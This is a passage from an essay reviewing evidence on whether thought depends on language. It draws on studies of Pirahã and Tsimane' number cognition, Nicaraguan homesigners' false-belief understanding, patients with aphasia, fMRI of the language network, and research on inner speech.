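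Their answers were close to the right number on average, so they had probably understood the task. The coefficient of variation was about 0.15, similar to that of college students when they estimate. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent even four or five exactly. But one of his results doesn't fit this conclusion well, because people copied rows of seven to ten batteries almost perfectly when he spaced them unevenly. They probably treated each row as several groups of two or three.

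Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first tested what Pirahã number words mean. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used the supposed word for "one" only for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used the same word for as many as six. So the word probably means something like "few", and the language seems to have no word for exactly one. The researchers then asked 14 adults to match the number of spools in a row with rubber balloons. With an evenly spaced row in view, the adults were right in 54 of 56 trials. When the row pointed away from them, or the experimenter covered it, they were right in only 24 of 56.

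These people could therefore tell that a match had to be exact. But they could succeed by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing the total. Frank and colleagues call number words a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of an exact quantity when the objects are out of sight or somewhere else. They suspect that Gordon's participants did worse at simple matching because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface.

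Caleb Everett's *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013) offers a different explanation. He and the linguist Keren Madora repeated three of the tasks with 14 adults in another village, using the same sort of spools and balloons.

| Task | Frank and colleagues | Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row in view, side by side | 54 of 56 right | 32 of 56 right |
| Match a row at a right angle | 24 of 56 right | 24 of 56 right |
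| Match a row after it is covered | 24 of 56 right | 24 of 56 right |

Frank's team had unknowingly worked in a village where Madora had previously taught people to count with newly invented number words. Everett thinks her teaching best explains why the villagers could match by sight, though he admits that he cannot be certain. One reason for doubt is that when Frank's team asked people how many spools there were, they answered only with the three old words, not Madora's. But her lessons also included matching exercises, which could have taught them to pair objects without teaching them to count. Either way, matching large sets by sight seems to be a technique that people can have without using number words, but do not always have.

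The Pirahã also lack money, schools and most other reasons to care about exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues therefore tested four deaf adults in their twenties in Nicaragua (*Number without a language model*, 2011). These adults could not hear Spanish and had never had the chance to learn a sign language, so they communicated with homesigns, gestures they had made up themselves. They had jobs and hearing friends, and they could recognise and compare banknotes, but none had attended school regularly. For comparison, the researchers tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language.

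The homesigners used their fingers to tell others how many things there were. They were always right for up to three objects on a card, but for more than three they held up the right number of fingers in only 44% of trials, even with unlimited time. One man held up nine fingers for ten sheep. They had similar trouble matching a set of counters or a series of knocks on the fist. With more than three items, the homesigners were right in 33% of trials, the unschooled hearing adults in 91% and the signers in 94%. So neither deafness nor a lack of schooling by itself explains the result.

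Another test showed that the homesigners had the idea of an exact number. An experimenter put objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers, then stirred the objects, took one out or doubled them. The homesigners held up the same number of fingers in 97% of trials when the number of objects had not changed, and never when it had. Their new answers nearly always changed in the right direction. They understood that taking one object away leaves a different number, but they had no reliable way of finding out which. When the counters were in view, they sometimes raised a finger for each one. None of them thought of doing this with knocks, which are harder to keep track of.

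A counting word helps here because it stands for the whole set. Someone who counts eight spools pairs each spool with a word in a fixed order, and the last word gives the total. They can then walk to another hut, remembering only "eight", and count out balloons until they reach the same word. Because of the fixed order, each word also means one more than the word before. A homesigner's eight raised fingers stand for eight separate things, and the homesigner can easily raise one too few without noticing.

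Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave a matching task to thirty Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, some of whom could count much further than others. Each person switched from exact matching to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to. This is the best evidence that exact matching depends on number words, because all of these people share a language and much the same way of life. It is still a correlation, though, and people who deal with exact quantities more often may both learn more number words and become better at matching. In research published in 2026, speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, handled numbers up to twenty about as well as Portuguese speakers did. This fits the same account, but the tasks stopped at twenty, so they could not show whether accuracy falls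 for larger numbers, which Awetý has no words for.

*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, however, describes research in which Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, lack words for large exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne. The Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers relied on how the objects were arranged, which the Melbourne children rarely did. In Nicaragua, Flaherty and Senghas (2011) tested 30 deaf and 10 hearing people for *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults* and concluded that living in a culture that uses numbers is not enough for people to assess large sets exactly. But according to a Columbia University summary of the project, some adults who could not recite a list of number signs could still do so in certain situations.

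People can have the idea of an exact quantity without number words, but they usually need those words to remember large quantities reliably. This is much narrower than a dependence on language as a whole, since the Pirahã have a complete language and make the same errors with hidden objects as the homesigners. Spaepen and colleagues think that tallies, written numerals or an abacus might work as well as number words. Without another tool, people may have to use the words each time they remember an exact number, because English speakers also fall back on estimating when their verbal system is busy with something else.

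Lack of early language may also cause harm unrelated to missing number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) finds that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who met their first language late had difficulty even with small quantities. This is surprising, because infants, monkeys, fish and horses can represent small quantities, and so could the adult homesigners. Infants and animals do this without number words, so a lack of those words probably doesn't explain the children's difficulty. A more general effect of growing up with little communication, perhaps on attention or memory, seems more likely.

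### Understanding false beliefs

Bermúdez's theory predicts that people without a language cannot think about other people's beliefs. Deaf signers in Nicaragua have provided a test of this as well. When schools for deaf children opened there in the late 1970s, the pupils began to create a sign language. Younger children later learned it from them and made it richer, so the older signers had grown up with a more limited form. They had company and some schooling, but few signs for thinking and knowing.

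In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed both generations for two years. They counted how often people used signs for mental states and gave them a picture-based false-belief task that required very little language. The older signers, already adults, used few signs for mental states and at first failed the false-belief task, which most four-year-olds pass. Over the two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

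This is good evidence against the view that the ability simply matures with age or comes from spending time with other people, since the adults had lived among other people for decades. It also suggests that the ability can develop late. But the sample was small, and people could have learned the signs because they had become more interested in what others think. Conversation could also explain the result, because people who talk more about misunderstandings have more chances to learn that others can be wrong.

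*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) extends the comparison to adult homesigners, who had relatively ordinary social lives but no shared language. They could work out what someone else sees from another position. They also did as well as the comparison groups when asked where an object appears in a photograph taken before it was moved. As in a false-belief task, the correct answer differs from where the object is now. But the homesigners did worse than the comparison groups when asked about a person's belief, even though the task used little language.

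The photograph result makes it unlikely that the homesigners misunderstood the questions or could not remember where things had been. The comparison groups included older signers of the new language and hearing adults with minimal schooling, and not everyone in them passed the false-belief tasks either, so schooling may contribute to passing them. Still, the homesigners' difficulty seems to be stronger evidence of an ability that depends on language than any of the results on elimination, and it is roughly what Bermúdez predicted. But if infants do understand false beliefs, language must help with something else, such as using that understanding to answer a question.

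## Thinking in adults who have lost language

The homesigners in Nicaragua never had a full language, so their trouble understanding false beliefs could mean that people need language to learn to reason about such beliefs, or that they need it every time they do so. Studying adults who grew up with a language and later lost it can help distinguish these possibilities, because they should also lose the ability if people need language every time they use it.

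Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, but usually understand a good deal. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but much of what they say is meaningless and they understand little. Global aphasia severely affects both speaking and understanding. Romanes had mentioned aphasia in his argument with Müller, and specialists have long recognised that people who lose language do not necessarily lose their intelligence. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, people with aphasia may still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles and manage the family's finances. But they may have learned these skills before the injury, so problems they have never seen are a better test.

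### Locating the language network

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson describe the language network in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) as a connected set of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond to speech, writing and signs, and are active when people understand or produce sentences. They respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to made-up ones, which suggests they process both grammar and word meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish this network from Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which they think plan speech movements and recognise speech sounds, respectively. If they are right, repeating syllables may occupy the speech areas while leaving most of the language network free.

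The network's position differs from person to person. When researchers average many people's scans, neighbouring areas with different functions can seem to overlap, so researchers now often locate the network in each person first. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Participants lie in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. They read ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words such as "bizby acworrily midaral", one word at a time and at the same pace. Earlier scans of 220 people indicate roughly which regions to search. Within each region, the researchers select the tenth of the tissue whose response to sentences most exceeds its response to made-up words. They then measure how that tissue responds during other tasks.

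### Finding rules and drawing conclusions

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, used this approach to study logical reasoning. They scanned 29 native English speakers and used three reasoning tasks, each done by at least 17 of the participants.

In the first task, participants had to discover the rule that turned one list of digits into another. In one example, [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8]. The rule might be to copy the last number to the front, or the second number, or the largest, since all three fit both lists. The three rules give different results for a longer list such as [8, 4, 2]. Copying the last number gives [2, 8, 4, 2], the second gives [4, 8, 4, 2] and the largest gives [8, 8, 4, 2]. Participants typed their answer, learned whether they were right and went on to another list. Someone who tried [8, 8, 4, 2] and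 was wrong could drop the third rule and keep the other two.

After eight lists, participants saw a diagram of the correct rule and applied it to two more lists. Kean and colleagues compared brain activity while people looked for the rule with activity while they applied it. People read digits and typed answers in both conditions, so the difference should reflect the search for a rule. The comparison is imperfect because people always applied the rule last, after some practice.

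The second task used syllogisms. An easy one has the form "If the box is heavy, it is not empty. The box is heavy. So it is not empty." A harder one is "If the box is heavy, it is not empty. The box is empty. So it is not heavy." The two have much the same words and grammar, but the second requires people to reason backwards from the fact that the box is empty. Half of the problems used made-up words in place of the nouns and adjectives, so people could not rely on what they knew about boxes.

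In the third task, participants picked the one of four geometric patterns that did not follow the rule. In the easy version, one shape plainly looked different from the others, so participants needed little reasoning. In the hard version, they had to find a possible rule and work out which pattern broke it.

| What people did | Comparison | Extra response of the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | Read made-up words | 1.55 |
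| Looked for a list rule | Applied a known rule | 0.26 |
| Judged harder syllogisms | Judged easier ones | −0.04 |
| Judged harder patterns | Judged easier ones | 0.15 |

The figures are percentage changes in the scanner's signal, and only the first two differ reliably from zero. The network responded only slightly when people looked for a list rule, and less than it did when they read made-up words.

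The syllogisms are harder to interpret. The network responded strongly to both the easier and the harder ones, which would be expected from reading alone but also fits the view that people deduce in words. If the network were used for deduction, it should have responded more strongly to the harder syllogisms, which took people longer and led to more mistakes. It didn't, and it responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length that contained no logical problem.

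Both the list task and the pattern task clearly activated the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult problem. The harder syllogisms activated other frontal and parietal areas. So the tasks were demanding enough for fMRI to detect reasoning, and the activity it detected was mostly outside the language network. But fMRI is slow, and Kean and colleagues accept that it could miss brief activity. It might barely register a participant silently saying "last one first". Electrodes implanted in some patients' brains for medical reasons might detect this.

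Overlapping activity would also be hard to interpret, as another experiment shows. *Seeing inferences* reports that people who drew conclusions from wordless scenes used brain areas similar to those involved in verbal reasoning. They may have been describing the scenes to themselves, but the paper instead proposes that both tasks use the same logical steps, and that understanding language depends on logic more than researchers usually recognise.

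### Two patients with severe loss of grammar

To find out whether people need the language network to reason, Kean and colleagues tested two men with extensive damage to it. S.A., 78, had lost most of his language at 45 after an infection inside the skull. G.S., 50, had suffered a stroke two years earlier. Both performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where a listener can work out who splashed whom only from the word order.

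The men did the list task on paper, moving on to a new rule once they had answered four lists in a row correctly. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed reliably from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. G.S. also sketched some of the rules, including one that reverses a list and one that adds each number's position after it, turning [8, 3] into [8, 1, 3, 2]. On a standard test in which people complete geometric patterns, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26, both well above the average for their ages.

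Two patients are enough to refute the claim that nobody can find such rules without grammar, but too few to show how many people could. Kean and colleagues had few candidates because such severe language loss is rare. People with milder aphasia would have made a weaker test, since they might reason with the language they had left. The results are also weaker evidence about deduction than about finding rules, because the men could not do the syllogisms, which are in words, and completing patterns takes both kinds of reasoning.

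S.A. had some language left too. When Ivanova and colleagues tested him about ten years earlier, he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. He could not name any of 60 pictures aloud, but he named 24 in writing. On spoken sentences like the one about the diver, he got 49 out of 100 right, about what he would have got by guessing. So he had lost most of his grammar but still understood many words. His case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people reason by forming sentences, but weaker evidence against the idea that they need single words to retain concepts.

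Rosemary Varley, one of Kean's co-authors, had been studying such patients for many years. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal described a patient with severe loss of grammar who could reason about causes and about what other people think. In 2005 Varley's team reported that patients who had lost grammar could still do arithmetic. In 2006 Ian Apperly and co-workers reported that a patient with severely impaired grammar understood that someone can have a false belief and that one person can be wrong about what another believes.

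Bermúdez argues that people need sentences to think about thoughts. If they needed a sentence each time, Apperly's patient should have failed. But the adult homesigners did badly on similar questions. Together, these results suggest that language helps people learn to understand false beliefs, but that they can use that understanding later without it. Lupyan et al., who give language a much larger role in thinking than Fedorenko does, draw much the same conclusion from aphasia. They point out that people mostly learn what others think by being told.

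### Is language for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues argue, partly from brain scans and studies of patients, that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought, and that its structure makes more sense as a tool for communication.

They argue that language is not sufficient for thought by pointing to people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who may have fairly typical language despite intellectual disabilities, and to people who reason badly after brain damage but speak normally. These cases are evidence against the idea that language alone produces normal reasoning. They are only weak evidence against the identity thesis, because these people still think. Refuting Müller's claim that there is no language without thought would require finding someone who used language meaningfully without thinking at all.

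The argument about structure rests on features common across languages. Frequent words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Languages also keep related words close together. In "Lana ate five apples", "five" belongs with "apples", and listeners would find it harder to connect the two if many words came between them. An analysis of 37 languages found that related words are closer together than they would be in random order.

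Noam Chomsky has argued that language must be mainly for thinking, because a system for communication would not contain so much ambiguity. Fedorenko and colleagues think the ambiguity suggests the opposite. Listeners can usually tell from the context which meaning a speaker intends, so speakers can use the same short words for several things. People's own thoughts do not seem ambiguous to them, and a system designed for thinking would have no reason to be ambiguous. This is a good answer to Chomsky, but it doesn't show that people never think in language. Something that developed for one purpose can later serve another, as Fedorenko and colleagues note about evolution.

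### Patients who reason badly

Many people with aphasia do have trouble reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people with and without aphasia who had had strokes on the left side of the brain. In one task, participants sorted cards by the colour, shape or number of the figures on them. They were told only whether each choice was right, so they had to work out which feature to use, and the rule changed without warning. The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 out of six sorts, while the 35 without aphasia completed 4.4. Those who had the most trouble understanding language did worst, and nobody with Wernicke's aphasia completed more than one sort.

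In another comparison, 37 people with aphasia and 23 without put pictures in order to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 35% on average, and those without scored 61%. Finding the missing part of a drawing takes less reasoning, and on that task the averages were 49% and about 69%. After adjusting for the size of the injury and several other differences, Baldo and colleagues found a reliable gap only on the story task. They conclude that language supports reasoning in particular.

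That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The two gaps, 26 and about 20 points, are not very different. By the test's norms, more people with aphasia were impaired at finding missing parts (19%) than at ordering pictures (14%). The aphasia group also had injuries more than four times as large on average, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that difference.

Kean and colleagues argue that such correlations between worse language and worse reasoning could arise even if the two abilities were entirely separate. The language network lies close to areas that do other kinds of thinking, so a stroke that damages one will often damage the other. They therefore regard a patient who has lost language but reasons well as more informative than a group in which both tend to decline together.

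In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of damage by estimating how much of the injury in each of 80 patients fell within the language network and how much within the multiple-demand network. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems (a correlation of −0.30), but damage to the language network made almost no difference (0.04). The pattern reversed when patients listed as many words as they could with a given first letter. This supports Kean's explanation, but the researchers excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so their results provide little evidence about people who have lost most of their language.

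A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested 227 patients on a difficult pattern task. Only those with damage to the frontal lobes did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right had a larger effect than damage on the left. The larger effect on the right is hard to explain if people use language to solve such patterns, since language depends mainly on the left side of the brain in most people.

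Baldo and colleagues argue more convincingly that the patients in earlier studies had mainly lost grammar and could still understand single words, as S.A. could. The researchers agree that grammar and reasoning are separate, and their own patients of this kind also reasoned fairly well. A better test would be people with severe Wernicke's aphasia, who have trouble understanding even simple words. Baldo and colleagues looked through their data for such people who still reasoned well, and found none on the card task.

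The story task's results are less clear. One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70%, which Baldo and colleagues describe as moderately impaired, but the patients without aphasia averaged only 61%. Card sorting may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to language, such as having to give up a rule that has just been working. Apperly's patient did very badly on card sorting despite understanding complicated false beliefs.

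Evidence about arithmetic is also divided. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial difficulty with numbers, although some keep their mathematical skills, as Varley found. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, earlier studies consistently found the most severe problems in people with global aphasia. Some of this difficulty may come from losing number words, which people usually need to remember large exact quantities. But Fedorenko and colleagues point out that someone can use the written figure 9 without the word "nine", so a person who has lost the words may still have other symbols to calculate with.

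### Keeping people's speech busy

Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy adults by having them speak during a task. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues used a task like the one with the blue wall in Carruthers's example. Participants lost their bearings in a rectangular room, then had to find an object hidden in one corner by combining the room's shape with the colour of a wall. They often failed while repeating speech aloud. Baldo and colleagues report that tapping a rhythm disrupts people much less in studies like this, and conclude that the problem is not just a loss of attention.

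Carruthers predicted this result, but later work weakened it. Other researchers found a similar effect but concluded that language is helpful rather than crucial. In 2010 Varley and co-workers gave the task to five people with aphasia and found that they could do it without relying on language, though the researchers thought language probably helps most people. If combining shape with colour required sentences, people with severe loss of grammar should have failed.

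Kean and colleagues also set out what an experiment of this kind must show. Suppose people solve 80% of some puzzles in silence and 60% while repeating words. They may do worse only because it is hard to do two things at once. The experimenter therefore needs a second distraction that does not involve language, and must check that it is as difficult as repeating words when people do each on its own. Repeating words must then reduce performance on the puzzles reliably more than the other distraction does, and it is not enough for one drop to be statistically significant and the other not. The non-verbal distraction must also interfere with some other task, because otherwise it may be too weak to disrupt anything.

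Even a well-designed experiment might not reveal what people were using language for. Repeating syllables mostly occupies the brain areas that produce and recognise speech. If it makes a puzzle harder, that may be because it stops people from silently repeating a number they need to remember. Kean and colleagues are right that this would not show that words or grammar carry out the reasoning, but it would show that speech helps people reason, much as a written note does.

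### Separate brain areas and causal influence

Lupyan et al. argue that Fedorenko's group draws too strong a conclusion from the separation of language and reasoning in the brain. Visual areas are also separate from the language network, but hearing a word can help people see an image they would otherwise miss. People also learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and people with aphasia often struggle to focus on one property, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Lupyan et al. think that parts of language become specialised with practice, as other skills do, and still influence the rest of the mind.

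They make the same point about language models. A model may use one set of connections to make verbs agree with nouns and another to diagnose a patient, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that its ability to diagnose does not depend on language.

Their criticism is weaker against the evidence from patients than against brain scans, which cannot by themselves show that one area has no influence on another. If S.A. can find rules with most of his language network destroyed, the network can't be essential to finding them, at least in his case. Still, other parts of his brain may have learned to do what the network once did, since he had had more than thirty years to recover. But his grammar never came back, so if other parts did take over, they were not doing everything the network had done for language.

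Researchers can avoid this problem by briefly disrupting activity in a healthy brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports that magnetic stimulation of part of Broca's area made people worse at a linguistic reasoning task but not at logical deduction. This evidence is useful, but the paper describes it as preliminary. Also, if Fedorenko is right that Broca's area plans speech, it is not the ideal place to test whether people reason with words and grammar.

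Ivanova and colleagues found the opposite mismatch between scans and patients, with the language network active during a task that people can do without it. They showed people drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer, and asked whether each event was plausible. In healthy adults, the language network responded more to this question than to one about which way the drawing was moving, which fits poorly with Fedorenko's later statement that the network is largely inactive when people judge events. But S.A. got 91% of the judgements right and another patient, P.R., got 85%, compared with 96% for healthy people. When the patients had to match sentences to the same drawings, S.A. got only 61% right and P.R. did no better than chance. Since P.R. scored well below the healthy group on the drawings, the network may still contribute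 to judging them.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lupyan et al. say that language influences thinking, but that this does not mean people think in words. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people learn ideas and keep track of intermediate results, although they think numerals and diagrams may do the same. The two sides disagree mainly about how much words help.

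### The claims that fit the evidence

Müller could say that S.A. still had enough words to think with. But if thought and language are one thing, as Müller held, it is odd that S.A. could lose so much language and still score well above average on patterns. The results are also evidence against constitutive dependence as a claim about all reasoning, especially if that language must include grammar, but they do not rule out narrower versions. Some reasoning may require people to understand words, and Carruthers's claim about conscious thoughts that people could report in words is hard to test with puzzles.

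The expressive view fits the evidence if it allows that language helps memory and learning. The structuring thesis also fits, if the divisions language makes in thought can remain after most of the language is lost. Developmental dependence fits too, and a comparison between S.A. and a woman known as Chelsea gives some reason to believe it.

Chelsea was born deaf and had no language or schooling until she was 32, when she received hearing aids. Baldo and colleagues report that she then learned many words but very little grammar. S.A. also understood many words and had little grammar, but he had learned a full language as a child. He got all 36 items right on a version of the pattern test meant mainly for children, while Chelsea scored below the tenth percentile. She solved every item that only required matching a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how several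 things were related. This could mean that people need to learn a language early in life to reason well about relations, but Chelsea had also missed all her schooling. Her parents, who had left school after sixth and ninth grade, scored in the normal range on a harder version, so a short education does not seem to prevent this kind of reasoning, but having no schooling might.

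## Inner speech and what people can report of their thinking

S.A. found number rules despite having lost most of his language. People with intact language often talk themselves through such problems, aloud or silently, and can usually say afterwards how they reached the answer. Both the talk during the problem and the later explanation look like evidence of thinking, but they are not equally good evidence.

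### One multiplication done aloud

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 without paper, talking aloud as they work. They say, "Six sevens are forty-two. Two, carry four. Six fours are twenty-four, and four is twenty-eight. Two hundred and eighty-two." They do the same with the thirty, get 1,410, add the two numbers and say 1,692. When a friend asks how they did it, they say that they multiplied by six, then by thirty, and added the results.

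When someone multiplying six by seven says "six sevens are forty-two", saying the words may be how they get the answer. Many people learned the multiplication table as a chant, so saying the first half of a line brings up the second half, and they don't know the answer before the words come. But they could also remember the number 42 without words and then say it, and a listener could not tell which had happened.

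"Two hundred and eighty-two" is a record. The person needs the number again after working out 1,410 and thinking about several other numbers. The record works like the note on paper in Clark's comparison, and a written 282 would work equally well. One could test whether the person relies on the spoken record by tampering with it. If the friend muttered "two hundred and ninety-two" at the wrong moment and the person continued from that number, the answer would be 1,702. Researchers use the same idea to test whether language models rely on the steps they write.

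The person gives the friend an account after reaching the answer, so the account cannot have helped to produce it. It may or may not be true. Someone working silently might notice that 47 is nearly 50, take fifty 36s (1,800), and subtract three 36s (108), which also gives 1,692. If asked about it a week later, they might describe the method they learned at school, because that is how they think they multiply.

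The same words can have more than one role. When a pupil says "two hundred and eighty-two" aloud partway through a problem, the words help the pupil remember the number and also let a listening teacher know how far the pupil has got. But words support the claim that thought constitutively depends on language only if a step of the thinking is carried out in them, and then only for that step. A person's account of how they thought is evidence only if they had some way of knowing how they thought.

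### Vygotsky on speech turned inward

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children first use words with other people and only later use them to think. His *Thinking and Speech* (1934) starts from the way small children talk while they play, seemingly to no one. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had called this egocentric speech. Piaget thought that it merely accompanied what the child was doing and died out as the child learned to take account of listeners. Vygotsky thought that it turned into silent inner speech at about school age. He compared this to a child who stops counting on their fingers but keeps counting in their head.

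Two of his observations support this. Children talked to themselves more when a task became difficult, as one would expect if the talk helped them think. Their talk also became harder for others to follow between the ages of three and seven. If it were dying out because children were learning to speak for listeners, it should have become easier to follow.

Vygotsky also tested Piaget's account directly. If children talk to themselves because they have not yet adapted to other people, they should do it more when other people matter less. Vygotsky first measured how much children talked to themselves in an ordinary group. When he put them with children who were deaf or spoke another language, most stopped talking to themselves altogether, and the rest did it an eighth as much on average. When they were among strangers, behind a table in a corner, or alone, it fell to about a sixth of its earlier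 level. It fell by nearly as much when they sat far from the others in a large hall, when an orchestra drowned out their voices, or when they had to whisper.

He concluded that young children have not yet separated talking to themselves from talking to others, so they stop talking to themselves when they cannot talk to others. The results count against Piaget, but the children may have been talking to the others and given up when nobody could understand or hear them. The increase in talk on harder tasks is better evidence that it helps with thinking, although a child who is stuck may also be hoping for help.

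In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner gives an everyday example of words passing from adults to children. Many cultures have rhymes for tying shoes, in which the loops are rabbit ears. The rhyme keeps the steps in order and the child's attention on the laces, and the child can later say it without an adult. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of research on children and adults, concludes that inner speech has significant functions in thinking, and that some of them reflect its origins in childhood.

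Vygotsky argued that speech gets shorter as it turns inward. When people waiting for the B tram see it approach, they say only "coming" or "B", because everyone knows what they are talking about. People talking to themselves always know what they are talking about, so they can leave out the subject and keep only what they have to say about it. Vygotsky compared the missing subject to the remainder that a pupil keeps in mind while multiplying. He also mentioned a study in which twelve-year-olds thought the sentence "Les montagnes de la Suisse sont belles" as a row of initial letters, with a vague outline of hills behind them.

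Vygotsky's claim that inner speech always leaves out the subject is too strong. He inferred it from children's audible speech, and adults often report whole sentences. But if much inner speech is this abbreviated, someone who thinks aloud in a way that others can follow is already adding words that the inner speech left out.

Vygotsky called thought and speech "a unity but not an identity". He held that they have separate roots in early childhood, which conflicts with Müller's thesis. He also held that thoughts change and develop as people put them into words, and rejected the idea that words only express finished thoughts.

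### Wordless thoughts and a beeper

Galton had described his wordless thinking from memory, and could choose his own examples. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method that reduces both problems. As Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe it in *Unsymbolized thinking*, participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments, typically six times a day. They immediately note down what they were experiencing when the beep began, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within 24 hours. Each participant usually does this on about six days.

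People report inner speech, images, feelings and sensations, as well as what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. One participant, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure the thought was about Julio and the two vehicles, but she experienced no words or images. In a group of 30 students, 22% of the sampled moments included such thinking. Its frequency ranged from zero for eight of the students to 80% of samples for at least one.

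Another participant, Evelyn, had been watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper that provider was than her own. In the interview, she described the thought in different words each time, but with the same meaning. People who report inner speech soon become confident of the exact words and tend to stick to them. This difference is useful because it does not depend on Evelyn's opinion about whether she thinks in words. But people often remember what a sentence meant after forgetting its wording, so Evelyn could have thought in words and forgotten them before the interview.

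Carruthers accepts that people have wordless thoughts but denies that these are conscious. He thinks that when the beeper sounds, people quickly work out what they must have been thinking and mistake this for observing it. One participant, Diane, was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she seldom ate breakfast and that the cereal was expensive. Anyone who knew Diane's habits and saw her looking at the price could have guessed these thoughts.

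Hurlburt and Akhter reply that people who were guessing would choose an explanation they found plausible, but many participants believe that all thinking is in words and are uncomfortable reporting a thought that had none. Beginners also tend to report inner speech and withdraw the claim after more practice. This is a good reply, but beginners withdraw the claim after talking to interviewers who expect to find unsymbolized thinking. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that interviewers might lead people towards it, and they ask for studies by independent researchers. Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, also moved some way towards Carruthers, writing that his method gives some support to the view that people know their own beliefs and desires by interpretation.

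Even a perfectly accurate report from Abigail would show only that she was not aware of any words. Hurlburt and Akhter take no position on whether there were words outside her awareness. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* examines such reports in detail, and other psychologists credit them with suggesting that unsymbolized thinking uses the same processes as inner speech without the experience of sound. This is close to Müller's reply to Galton that the words were there but unpronounced. Unlike Müller's reply, it is something researchers could test, for example by checking whether the language network is active when people report such thinking.

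### People with little inner speech

Some people say that they hardly ever talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) investigated whether such people also perform differently. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low ones from 1,037 who had completed a questionnaire about how they think. One item was about thinking through problems as a conversation with oneself.

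All the participants did four tasks. They read five words one at a time and then typed them in order. They looked at two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed. They alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next, and in some rounds they had no sign to remind them which to do. Finally, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

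| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recall five words that neither sound nor look alike | 4.19 right | 3.69 right |
| Recall five words that sound alike | 3.43 right | 3.02 right |
| Recognise rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognise rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternate adding and subtracting without a reminder | 94.6% | 93.2% |
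| Judge silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Inner speech was reliably related to accuracy in recall and rhyming, but not in the other two tasks. People took longer to tell two different dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat, as they would if they were silently naming the animals, but the delay was the same whatever their level of inner speech. This is another reason to doubt that words explain the effects of categories on perception, though Nedergaard and Lupyan point out that the task may be too quick for inner speech to matter.

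The difference between the groups disappeared among people who talked aloud while they tried to remember the words or judge the rhymes. Silent and audible speech therefore seem to work equally well for keeping track of how words sound. This evidence is only correlational, because people chose whether to talk. The sample was also small, since only 13 of the 46 people with less inner speech talked aloud in the recall task.

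People who alternate between adding and subtracting also have to remember which they did last. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for the other. Tapping a finger can evidently serve as a reminder in place of a word, much as writing on paper could in the multiplication.

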